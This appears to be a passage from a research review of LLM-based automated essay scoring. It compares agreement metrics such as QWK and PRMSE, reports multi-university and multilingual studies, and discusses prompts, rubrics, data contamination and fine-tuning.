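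*Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) adds small datasets to the conditions that make QWK unstable or misleading. It notes that researchers have used QWK for over two decades despite repeated criticism. The metric's most basic fault, which a replacement would have to address, is that it counts every difference from the human score as the model's error.

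### Measuring accuracy against the true score

The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) compares a model with the true score instead of with one noisy rating:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(M, T)}{\text{var}(T)}$$

MSE(M, T) is the average squared difference between the model's scores and the true scores. PRMSE is 1 if the model predicts the true scores perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Nobody can observe true scores, but if some essays have two human scores, the differences between those scores give the variance of the raters' errors. Subtracting that variance from the average squared difference between the model's scores and one rater's scores leaves MSE(M, T).

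Suppose again that two raters correlate at 0.60, with an error variance of 0.40, and that a model's squared difference from one of them averages 0.50. Subtracting the error variance leaves a squared difference of 0.10 from the true scores, so the model's PRMSE is 1 − 0.10/0.60, or 0.83. The second rater's squared difference from the first averages 0.80, and the same subtraction leaves 0.40, for a PRMSE of only 0.33. The model is much closer than the second rater to the scores raters as a group would give, although both were compared with the same noisy rater on the same essays.

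Stretching a model's scores to maximize QWK lowers PRMSE. PRMSE is highest when the model's scores are less spread out than the true scores, and how much less depends on how well the model predicts the true scores.

PRMSE has no accepted minimum, and estimates of it can be unstable. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a poor PRMSE of 0.25 but a good QWK of 0.86 and almost no bias. They take this as evidence that thresholds for other indices don't apply to PRMSE. But the PRMSE and QWK are hard to reconcile, because a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.72 on the same responses if the automated scores were about as spread out as the human ones. The low PRMSE may reflect a small or unusual set of double-scored responses, since programmes often have two ratings for only a fraction of the total. In the test that Casabianca and colleagues analysed in detail, 568 of 11,532 students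 had two ratings.

Tian and colleagues used PRMSE as well as QWK in their study of LLM graders for American schools, because QWK assumes the human score is correct, while PRMSE allows for rater error. They acknowledge that PRMSE requires more than one human score. It therefore can't be used in studies where only one person scored each text, such as those of Turkish emails and British bioscience essays. The alternative annotator test also allows for disagreement among raters, but it needs at least three raters.

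### Separating severity, prompts and models

An index of agreement combines every kind of error in one number. Many-facet Rasch models separate some of them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to human and LLM ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the quality of summary i, ρ<sub>r</sub> the severity of rater r (not a correlation), δ<sub>d</sub> the difficulty of scoring well on dimension d, and τ<sub>c</sub> the threshold between scores c and c + 1. If a summary is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from one rater, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 from a rater one unit more severe are 0.37 to 1, a probability of 27%. A rater who overuses middle scores has thresholds further apart, because only a large change in quality moves that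 rater's scores out of the middle.

The method can put raters who scored different essays on one scale, provided their work overlaps enough to link them. The study of summaries fitted the model to human and LLM raters separately, which lets the two groups have different thresholds. However, each fit has its own zero point, so readers cannot tell from the severity values alone which group is harsher. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit that draws on Rasch research, examines severity, halo effects, reliability and instability between model versions in essay scoring.

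Generalizability theory asks how much a score would change under different conditions of scoring. It divides the variance of the scores into a part that comes from real differences between essays and parts that come from raters, tasks, prompts or models. In the simplest case, where only the model varies, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{essay} \times \text{model}} / n}$$

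where n is the number of models whose scores the researcher averages. The second variance measures how far models differ over which essays are better. A model that is equally severe on every essay does not add to it.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies generalizability theory to human and LLM raters on the Advanced Placement Chinese exam, separating the effects of rater type, task and the trait being scored. It also reviews earlier research on Project Essay Grade, which found that the program's scores were about as reliable as human scores for most elementary pupils, but that struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings to be scored reliably.

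*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows that consistent scores across repeated runs can be misleading. The study examined LLM ratings of how well language learners suit their wording to a social situation, not ratings of essays. When the same model rescored the same responses with the same prompt, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. When Kishore also counted differences between prompts and models as error, the generalizability coefficient (G) for a single configuration was only 0.74. The largest source of error was disagreement between models about particular responses, which repeated runs of one model cannot reveal.

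Averaging several configurations should help, and three with a G of 0.74 each would together reach 0.90 if their errors were independent. But in generalizability theory, any error that all the models share counts as a real difference between essays, and Kishore lists shared bias among the method's limits. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the models agreed with each other slightly more than with human raters, with a median QWK of 0.53 against 0.48. A high G may therefore simply mean that the models make the same mistakes, and detecting those requires human scores.

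## Whether accuracy found in one setting holds in another

Most of the results so far come from one set of essays and one group of raters. A university that wants to use a model needs to know whether the model will be as accurate on its own students' work. Researchers can test this by running the same models on marked work from several institutions, but few have done so.

Corsi and colleagues reported the fullest test of this kind in October 2026, using psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University (Manchester Met) and the University of Nottingham.

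### The same models at three universities

The researchers collected 761 assignments that staff had already marked out of 100 for the students' degrees. The 133 from Cambridge were examination essays. The 456 from Manchester Met and 172 from Nottingham were coursework, which included research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. The average length at each university was between 1,325 and 1,730 words.

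In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked every assignment and were given no marked examples. Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and work out corrections, and tested the models on the other 608, so the choice of prompt did not inflate the results.

The table gives each model's QWK with the human marks and the best QWK from combining the three models. The last two rows give the typical error in marks (the square root of the average squared error), first for a weighted average of the models and then for a rater who gave every assignment the university's average mark.

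| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
| Best combination | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
| Typical error, models combined | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Typical error, same mark for all | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. The differences between models at one university are mostly small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between Cambridge (0.616) and Manchester Met (0.345) is not, since it is more than three standard errors if QWK behaves roughly like a correlation. Nottingham and Manchester Met are less than one standard error apart, so the study does not show that the models did better at one than at the other.

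At Cambridge, the combined models' typical error was about a fifth smaller than the error from giving every assignment the same mark. At Nottingham and Manchester Met it was only 4% to 6% smaller, and at Nottingham GPT-5.4 and Claude each did worse on their own than the constant mark. The combined models put 35% of Manchester Met's assignments in the right degree class. Giving every assignment an upper second (60 to 69) would have been right for 36% of them.

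All three models compressed the marks. An assignment that people marked 10 points higher than another got only 2.5 to 3 points more from the models on average (slopes of 0.25 to 0.30). Judging by published correlations between markers on compulsory psychology units, noise in the human marks alone would not lower the slope below about 0.47. The models were most accurate on assignments that people had marked between 60 and 64. On average they gave 11.6 marks too many to work marked below 50 and 11.9 too few to first-class work (70 and above).

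### Prompts that worked best in one place

Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model, covering every combination of these choices:

- **Rubric:** none, a short description of each grade band, or the university's full text.
- **Information about marks:** none, the share of assignments in each band, or those shares plus a warning that language models bunch their marks.
- **Procedure:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first.

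The full rubric helped none of the models and added 1.26 marks to Gemini's average error. Giving the models the share of assignments in each band cut the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini but had no effect on GPT-5.4's. The warning about bunching helped no model and made Claude slightly less accurate.

No prompt was best for more than one model, and no model had the same best prompt at all three universities. Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, and it ranked 18th of 27 at Cambridge, where the best prompt used the full rubric. When the researchers ranked all 27 prompts at each university, the correlations between the rankings ran from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median of about zero, so a prompt's rank at one university was almost no help in predicting its rank at another.

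The prompt rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest on 27 assignments at Cambridge, 32 at Nottingham and 87 at Manchester Met. GPT-5.4's best and worst prompts differed by only 0.7 marks in typical error, so chance would have changed their order from one university to the next even if the universities had been identical. A university with a few dozen marked assignments therefore can't reliably pick its best prompt, but the results don't establish whether a good general prompt exists.

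### Why averaging the models did not help

The best combination of models was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model at every university. Averaging works when raters make different errors. If three models have equally large errors and each pair of errors correlates at ρ, then

$$\frac{\text{error variance of the average}}{\text{error variance of one model}} = \frac{1 + 2\rho}{3}$$

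If the errors were unrelated, the typical error would fall by 42%. Their actual correlations were 0.90 to 0.93, which implies a fall of about 3%. Across all the test assignments, the typical error fell from about 9.6 marks to 9.3, which matches that prediction.

Much of this correlation arises because all the models marked strong work too low and weak work too high. Corsi and colleagues therefore recalculated it with the human mark held constant, and it was still 0.74 to 0.78. This means that among assignments with the same human mark, the three models tended to prefer the same ones. Each model gave nearly the same marks when it marked an assignment again, so randomness was not the cause.

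Some of these shared preferences are probably biases, but others may be correct. If a marker was too harsh on one assignment, three accurate models would all give it a higher mark. Marker error can hardly explain all of the agreement, though. The models' marks had an ICC of about 0.78 with one another, while their rank correlations with the human marks were only 0.42 to 0.49. If true quality were all the models had in common, two human markers would have to correlate at only about 0.2 to 0.3, well below the published 0.47. The models also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with people.

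### Correcting the level and the spread

Claude marked too low on average, and adding 3.9 to every mark it gave raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.39 marks to 6.71. Also stretching its marks to match the spread of the human marks raised QWK further but left the average error slightly higher than with no correction. For the combined models, stretching raised QWK by 0.043 and the average error by 1.15 marks.

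The two measures moved in opposite directions because stretching magnifies whatever separates an assignment from the average, whether the model was right about it or not. Suppose a model's average mark is correct, its marks correlate with the human marks at r, and its spread is k times theirs. Then

$$\frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of human marks}} = 1 + k^2 - 2rk$$

Squared error is smallest when k, the spread of the model's marks relative to that of the human marks, equals r, the correlation between the two. For the combined models, r is about 0.47 and k about 0.58, so their marks are already spread slightly more widely than would minimize the error. Stretching the marks until k is 1 raises the typical error by about 16%, while QWK rises from 0.41 to 0.47. With a correlation this low, bunched marks produce smaller errors, and a university could reduce both the bunching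 and the error only with a model that ranked the work better.

### Errors within grade bands

The models compress marks towards about 61, so they should do better at a university where most marks are near that point. This could explain why they did well at Cambridge, where 53% of the test assignments were in the 60s. Corsi and colleagues checked by splitting the gap in average error between Manchester Met (8.3 marks) and Cambridge (5.2) into two parts:

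$$\text{gap} = \sum_b (p_b^M - p_b^C)\,\frac{e_b^M + e_b^C}{2} + \sum_b (e_b^M - e_b^C)\,\frac{p_b^M + p_b^C}{2}$$

Here p<sub>b</sub> is the share of a university's assignments in grade band b, e<sub>b</sub> is the average error in that band, and M and C stand for the two universities. The first sum is the part of the gap due to different mixes of grades, and the second is the part due to different accuracy within the same band.

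The average error on work with marks in the 60s was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge, a difference of 3.0. This band made up 36% of the assignments at Manchester Met and 53% at Cambridge, an average of 44.5%. It therefore adds 3.0 × 0.445, or about 1.3 marks, to the part of the gap due to accuracy within bands. Over all four bands, that part comes to 2.75 marks, or 88% of the gap, and the mix of grades accounts for the other 0.38.

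That 88% may not be due to the models. If Manchester Met's markers were less consistent than Cambridge's, the extra noise would appear in the second sum. The universities also set different kinds of work. All the Cambridge work was examination essays, so the data cannot separate the effect of the university from that of examination conditions. Within Manchester Met, the average error did not differ significantly between essays, reports and other formats, although the models marked research reports 6.0 marks too low and coursework essays only 1.4 too low.

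The result of such comparisons can depend heavily on the index used. The combined models had the same average error at Nottingham as at Cambridge, 5.2 marks, but their QWK was lower at Nottingham (0.420 compared with 0.607) because the marks there were closer together.

### What the marks follow in the writing

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence length, cohesion, errors and word count, and reduced them to six composite measures. These six measures and the university together explained 38.5% of the variance in the combined models' marks, but only 11.1% of that in the human marks.

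Some of this difference comes from noise. Averaging three models removes some of their random variation, but the features still explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks alone. The human marks contain marking error, which no feature of the writing can predict. If two markers correlated at only 0.47, the features would explain about 24% of the variance in what the markers had in common. That is still less than for any of the models, so the models' marks probably depend more on measurable features of the prose than the human marks do.

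The researchers single out sentence complexity as predicting the models' marks but not the human ones, though this difference is uncertain. The coefficient was 0.34 for the combined models and 0.01 for people, but the 95% interval for people runs from about −0.32 to 0.34, so sentence complexity may predict human marks as strongly as it predicts the models' marks. The models' greater dependence on surface features also did not appear at every university. Their marks followed 29 of the 33 features more closely than human marks did at Manchester Met and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

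The study covers one discipline in one country, with only one moderated mark per assignment. The lack of marked examples is also an important limit. Corsi and colleagues left them out deliberately, arguing that examples turn a general model into a locally trained scoring system, whose accuracy reflects the examples as much as the model. But a university would still want such a system if it worked, and eight scored examples greatly improved GPT-4's results in Duolingo's study.

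### Severity and compression on different tests

*LLM Judges as Raters*, by Veerendra Sunkavalli, shows that a model's harshness can vary from one set of essays to another, so a single correction would not work everywhere. He had 12 models score 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, and 11 of them score 1,400 ASAP essays.

Relative to the human scores, some models were harsher on the Brazilian essays than on ASAP and others were more lenient, with changes ranging from −0.84 to 0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Large differences also appeared within ASAP. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, scored the stories in set 8 lower than the human raters did by 1% of the scale, and those in set 7 lower by 32%. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Brazilian essays changed severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations.

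Compression also varied between essay sets. To avoid mistaking noise for compression, Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater. All 11 models compressed their scores on sets 1 and 7, but there was no compression on set 2, and most models exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays on set 8. Compression, which Corsi and colleagues found at all three universities, is therefore common but not universal.

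### Italian coursework and Arabic exam answers

The worst results for any group of models in this literature come from an Italian university course. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 67 projects by master's students in psychology. Each project proposed a way to improve people's well-being in about 2,500 to 3,000 words. Human raters scored the projects out of 30 on coherence, originality, relevance and feasibility, and each model scored every project three times with the same rubric. The models' agreement with the human raters, measured by QWK, was between −0.04 and 0.02.

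These essays were unusually hard to tell apart. The human scores averaged 26.3 with a standard deviation of 2.2, and half were between 25 and 28. Claude scored nearly everything between 28 and 30, which would have limited its QWK to about 0.19 even if it had ranked the projects perfectly. The models also ranked the projects poorly, with rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.09, though with 67 projects the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3.

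The models' rankings also changed from run to run. For total scores, the highest consistency across the three runs (Kendall's W) was 0.42, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.13 between runs. Rankings this inconsistent cannot agree closely with those of other raters, though tied scores probably account for part of the inconsistency.

Two people scored each project, but Gaggioli and colleagues had no record of who gave which score, so they could not calculate how closely the two agreed. Experts might also have disagreed about which of these mostly high-scoring projects were best. The study is good evidence that these models were useless for ranking this class, but the task, the narrow range of scores and the language all differed from those in the usual English datasets, so it does not show that Italian was the obstacle.

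In *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?*, Rayed Ghazawi and Edwin Simpson tested language models on 2,046 exam answers by undergraduates at Umm Al-Qura University in Saudi Arabia. The answers covered 12 questions from four courses. Many were short, and all were scored from 0 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo reached a QWK of 0.45 without examples and 0.64 with three scored examples for each point on the scale. AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT that they fine-tuned on 1,432 of the answers, reached 0.88. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models score Arabic.

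GPT-4's accuracy varied widely between subjects and questions. With scored examples in the prompt, its QWK was 0.74 in environmental chemistry and 0.35 in biotechnology. On single questions it ranged from 0.09 to 0.93. Each question had only 16 to 42 test answers, which exaggerates the extremes, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Improvements to the prompt also did not carry over from one question to another. On a question about the definition of environmental chemistry, QWK rose from 0.30 with a brief English prompt to 0.74 with English instructions, Arabic course materials and scored examples. On a question in information science, the same changes raised it from 0.23 to 0.25.

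Ghazawi and Simpson write that LLMs agreed with the course director more closely than a second human rater did on 8 of the 12 questions. That count is based on the best of four set-ups for each question. GPT-4 with examples agreed more closely than the second rater did on only three questions.

They also tested whether Arabic might be harder because the tokenisers of models trained mostly on English split Arabic words into single characters, which makes the input much longer. A custom tokeniser cut the average input to Llama 2 from 1,532 tokens to 410 but improved agreement only slightly, so long inputs were not the main problem for that model.

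### Whether models have already seen the test essays

A model's agreement with human raters on a public dataset may not carry over to new essays if the model was trained on that dataset. ASAP's essays and scores have been online since 2012. The 1,000 essays in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* come from the public part of ASAP 2.0, which also includes scores. Developers collect huge amounts of training text from the web and rarely publish a full list of sources, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on these datasets.

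Having the essays in the training data would raise agreement substantially only if the model also learned to connect an essay with its score, or at least learned how that set of raters scored. This effect is hard to detect because the model could learn either without being able to recite any of the essays.

*LLM Judges as Raters* directly tests whether the models had memorised the essays. Sunkavalli gave 11 models the first 150 words of real essays from ASAP and the Brazilian collection and asked them to continue. He measured how closely each continuation matched the student's actual text, and compared the results with those for artificial essays written after the models' training had ended. No model showed signs of having memorised essays from either collection.

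He calls this a weak test because it detects only essays that a model can reproduce nearly word for word. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) argues that methods that do not search the training data have proved ineffective at detecting its overlap with test data. The negative result therefore barely changes the odds that ASAP was in the training data, though it makes it less likely that the models had memorized the essays.

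*MEGA* (2023), which covered language tasks other than essay rating, checked whether a model could describe a test dataset, whether the data could be read online and whether it was released before the model's training ended. It found a notable chance that the test data was in the training data, and warned that the true gap between English and other languages may therefore be wider than measured. The gap in essay rating could also be wider than measured, since the most widely used public essay collections are in English.

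Models' scores are indirect evidence against large-scale memorisation. A model that remembered ASAP's scores would agree closely with them, but GPT-5 mini's QWK on the first ASAP task was only 0.14 in the study by Mathew and colleagues. Li and colleagues found higher agreement on public datasets than on classroom writing, which could mean that models had trained on the public essays. But public collections also tend to have trained raters, common rubrics and a wide range of quality, all of which raise agreement even without memorisation.

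Withholding test scores keeps models from training on them only if the essays are new. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is a benchmark that combines 14 collections of essays and short answers and keeps the test scores on a private server. But 11 of the 14 were already public, so models may have trained on those copies. The British psychology assignments are better protected, because the researchers never published them and used only providers that agreed not to train on them. The QWK of 0.616 at Cambridge therefore can't come from memorised essays, and it is higher than many results on ASAP.

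## Whether newer models and better prompts raise agreement

Newer studies of LLM scoring usually differ from older ones in several ways. They may use a newer model, a longer prompt, a different kind of rubric or a model further trained on scored essays, and any of these could explain higher agreement with human raters. A few studies have varied one or two of these factors on the same essays, which makes each effect easier to judge.

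### Model generations and families

*Large language models and automated essay scoring of English language learner writing* (Pack, Barrett and Escalante, 2024) compared how four early models scored 119 placement essays by learners of English. The models were Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's scores agreed most closely with those of the human raters. Some models occasionally added their own text to an essay and then scored the result.

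Agreement has not risen steadily with newer models. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) tested ten models on 120 responses that 30 American college students wrote to four Advanced Placement Chinese exam tasks. Two certified raters had scored each response from 0 to 6. Averaged over the tasks and both raters, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for the overall score was 0.53 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for the newer o1. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.51 and Gemini 2.0 only 0.33. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 0.70, the same as the average QWK between the two human raters.

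The best model changed from task to task, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first on one story task but near the bottom on the other. Chance may explain many of these changes, because each task had only 30 responses, and with that few a QWK of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.79. One of the two human raters had also prepared the models by choosing examples and explaining how to apply the rubric. The models agreed more closely with that rater in 32 of 40 comparisons, so they may have learned that rater's own standards as well as the exam's. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring* (2025), a study of the same kinds of task, found two human raters more reliable overall than seven AI raters, though combining the two improved reliability.

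Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 541 essays by American third and fourth graders. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, did best. Claude came last with a plain prompt but second when the prompt included scored examples. The table shows QWK with human scores for this study, for Jiao and colleagues, and for Corsi and colleagues at two British universities.

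| Texts | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exam tasks (Jiao and colleagues) | 0.70 (3.5 Sonnet) | 0.64 (GPT-4o) | 0.51 (1.5 Pro) |
| Children's essays, plain prompt (Huang and Wilson) | 0.30 (Sonnet 4) | 0.46 (GPT-4o) | 0.43 (2.5 Flash) |
| Children's essays, fullest prompt (Huang and Wilson) | 0.69 (Sonnet 4) | 0.72 (GPT-4o) | 0.60 (2.5 Flash) |
| Cambridge exam essays (Corsi and colleagues) | 0.49 (Opus 4.6) | 0.61 (GPT-5.4) | 0.48 (3 Flash) |
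| Manchester Met coursework (Corsi and colleagues) | 0.33 (Opus 4.6) | 0.28 (GPT-5.4) | 0.32 (3 Flash) |

Claude and GPT each lead in some rows. Gemini leads in none, but in four of the five rows the researchers tested a Flash model, which Google sells as a faster and cheaper version.

In *Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding*, Keith, Pavlik and colleagues (2026) had language models check the course content in 67 criminology papers from an American university. For each theory, the models decided whether the student had listed, defined and correctly defined each of up to 13 concepts. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest error rate, at 13% of concepts, followed by GPT-4.1 (15%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (20%) and GPT-4.1 Mini (26%). The true rates of disagreement may be higher, because the researchers compared totals for each paper, so a concept wrongly credited could cancel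 out one wrongly missed.

Claude and GPT-4.1 correlated equally well with the human totals, but Claude was closer to the human raters in severity. It credited about 3% fewer of the possible concepts than people did, while GPT-4.1 credited 13% more. Gemini cost $178 to run, compared with $57 for GPT-4.1, but price was a poor guide to accuracy.

Two studies found that the best model depended on what it was scoring. In one of them, *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026), researchers used GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot (running GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 92 argumentative essays by Korean ninth-graders on several traits. The systems span about three years of development, but none was consistently closest to the human raters across the traits. All three gave higher and less varied scores than people did.

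In *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on work from a German computer science course. The models scored 55 draft research proposals and 110 reviews that students had written of each other's proposals. The researchers grouped the texts by their human scores on each criterion, then measured how far the distribution of a model's scores in each group differed from the human one. Claude was close to the human scores on both proposals and reviews. GPT-5.2 was the closest on proposals but among the furthest on reviews, though the differences between models on reviews were small.

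For one of the proposals, the models' scores covered the full 0-to-2 scale on whether the student had stated a clear research question. Two instructors gave 0 and 1. GPT-5.2 gave 0, Claude gave 1, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, gave 2 and described the question as clearly formulated.

The evidence so far does not support choosing a model by its maker, and there is little evidence that general progress in AI has by itself made scores from ordinary prompts more accurate. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, scored the original ASAP essays with an ordinary prompt and reached average QWKs of 0.430 and 0.446. Other researchers had obtained 0.415 with GPT-4 and a rubric, and 0.452 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024. The best evidence of improvement is Claude Fable 5.1's QWK of 0.748 on ASAP 2.0,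 but that result comes from 50 essays.

### Which changes to the prompt matter

The two studies that varied both model and prompt had different results on which matters more. Huang and Wilson found that changing the prompt raised QWK by 0.26 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.39 for Claude, while the best and worst models given the same plain prompt differed by 0.16. Keith and colleagues found that the model mattered considerably more than the prompt, which had no significant overall effect on correlation.

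A likely reason is that the prompts contained different kinds of information. Huang and Wilson began with the task, the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step. They then told the model to act as a rater familiar with writing at that age, and finally added five sample essays with their scores. Keith and colleagues gave no examples. They told the model that it was a teaching assistant, named the theorist, defined the concept, or explained what should count as a correct answer. Much of this information is probably already available to a capable model. Scored essays show how much a particular group of raters expects of an eight-year-old, which the model can't determine in advance.

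Even with examples, none of the three models matched the trained system in the same study, a current version of Project Essay Grade, which reached a QWK of 0.76. Two human raters reached 0.91 on the 57 essays both scored.

The examples must be well chosen. In 2024 Yoshida found that the choice and order of examples in the prompt affected GPT-3.5's scores more than GPT-4's. Adding two examples helped only some of the models that Mathew and colleagues tested, whereas adding one example for each score category greatly improved GPT-4's results on Duolingo's essays.

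Jin and colleagues tried to teach models the boundaries between scores without examples. They had each model give an essay a provisional score, then explain why it did not deserve the next score down or the next score up. This raised average QWK on ASAP from 0.430 to 0.462 for DeepSeek and from 0.446 to 0.473 for Qwen. Asking only why the essay did not deserve the lower score raised QWK more, to 0.471 for DeepSeek and 0.506 for Qwen. Both models had been scoring too low, and the one-sided question made them look for strengths. At least part of the gain therefore came from correcting their severity, and the same question would probably make a lenient model less accurate.

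Researchers have also asked models to score each trait separately. Lee and colleagues (2024), whose QWKs ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, did this and then combined the scores. With Mistral 7B, their QWK averaged 0.550 on ASAP and 0.587 on TOEFL11, while Shibata and Miyamura got only 0.429 and 0.133 when they asked a Mistral 7B model directly for a score. But Lee and colleagues also rescaled the combined scores, so the gain is not all due to scoring traits separately.

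Zyska and colleagues found that one prompt listing every criterion produced scores closer to the human scores than a separate prompt for each criterion, and cost less to run. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for separate prompts on literature reviews, so neither approach is clearly better.

Xiong and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is trial and error. They borrow a method from test construction called evidence-centred design, in which the designer decides, before writing a task, what ability the test should measure, what in a student's work would be evidence of it, and what kind of task would produce that evidence. A prompt written this way should tell the model which features of an essay count and how they relate to the score. The prompt's designer should also state in advance when it might fail, for example if rewording it changes the scores.

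They compared prompts designed this way with standard prompting methods and concluded that the approach is useful. It makes a prompt easier to inspect and criticise, which is a benefit even if accuracy stays the same. But it did not eliminate score compression, since gpt-oss-120b gave too many middle scores with all six prompts in their study. A prompt that works well in one setting also may not work well elsewhere. In the 27-prompt experiment by Corsi and colleagues, a prompt's rank at one university barely predicted its rank at another.

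### Holistic and analytic rubrics

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has one overall score per essay, ELLIPSE has six trait scores, and DREsS has three. The short prompt gave only the score scale and the names of any traits, and the long prompt added the full rubric. The table shows the results for the best model and one of the weakest, with bias in points.

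| Essays | Model | QWK, short prompt | QWK, full rubric | Bias, short prompt | Bias, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| ASAP 2.0 | gpt-oss-120b | 0.117 | 0.299 | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| ELLIPSE | gpt-oss-120b | 0.070 | 0.100 | −1.57 | −1.49 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
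| DREsS | gpt-oss-120b | 0.091 | 0.074 | −1.33 | −1.49 |

The full rubric raised agreement for all five models on ASAP 2.0, lowered it for all five on DREsS, and had mixed effects on ELLIPSE. Changes in severity seem to explain much of this pattern. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, QWK rose when the rubric made the model less harsh and fell when it made the model harsher. In the other, QWK did not change. A change in severity affects QWK by itself, so the rubric may have changed how harshly the models scored more than how well they judged the writing.

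Models agreed with human raters less on the trait scores in ELLIPSE than on the overall scores in ASAP 2.0, but the essays, writers and raters also differed, so the type of score may not explain the whole difference. Human raters also agreed with each other less on ELLIPSE, with an average QWK of 0.50 compared with 0.745 on ASAP 2.0. The best model fell below these human figures by similar amounts, 0.18 on ELLIPSE and 0.14 on ASAP 2.0, so much of the apparent difficulty of trait scoring may come from less reliable human scores.

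One study is not enough to judge a model. Agreement between gpt-oss-120b and human raters never exceeded 0.30 here, but it reached 0.81 to 0.89 on school pupils' stories with the best prompt in the study by Xiong and colleagues. The human scores in that study were exceptionally reliable, and the prompts and scoring scales were also different.

Kucia and colleagues found that models often scored traits such as grammar and conventions much more harshly than people did. This fits earlier evidence that models take marks off good essays for small errors. For content and organisation the bias was generally harder to detect. The researchers measured this by asking how many human-scored essays it would take before a 95% interval for the average bias excluded zero. If the gaps between model and human scores average b points and have a standard deviation of σ, the number is roughly

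$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

When σ is 0.8, about 4 essays are enough to detect a bias of 0.8 points, while detecting a bias of 0.1 takes about 250. Kucia and colleagues therefore recommend estimating such biases from a small human-scored sample and correcting the scores before considering more expensive training. But four essays would show only that the model is too harsh, and estimating the correction to within 0.1 points would still take about 250.

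### Further training and reinforcement learning

Training on human-scored essays produces a much larger gain than any of these prompts. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, to predict ASAP scores. Its average QWK was 0.784, compared with 0.506 for the best prompt they tried on the much larger Qwen3.7-Max.

They then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each essay the model wrote eight responses, each with feedback followed by a score. The reward was

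$$r = -\frac{|s - \hat{s}|}{0.1\,M} + r_{\text{feedback}}$$

where s is the human score, ŝ the model's score and M the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, M is 5, so an error of one point costs 2. The feedback reward is between 0 and 1. To calculate it, another LLM checked the feedback against a list of yes/no questions, for example on whether it was faithful to the essay. The full set had 166 questions for the eight essay tasks. Because these checks are slow, the researchers ran them at only about 5% of training steps.

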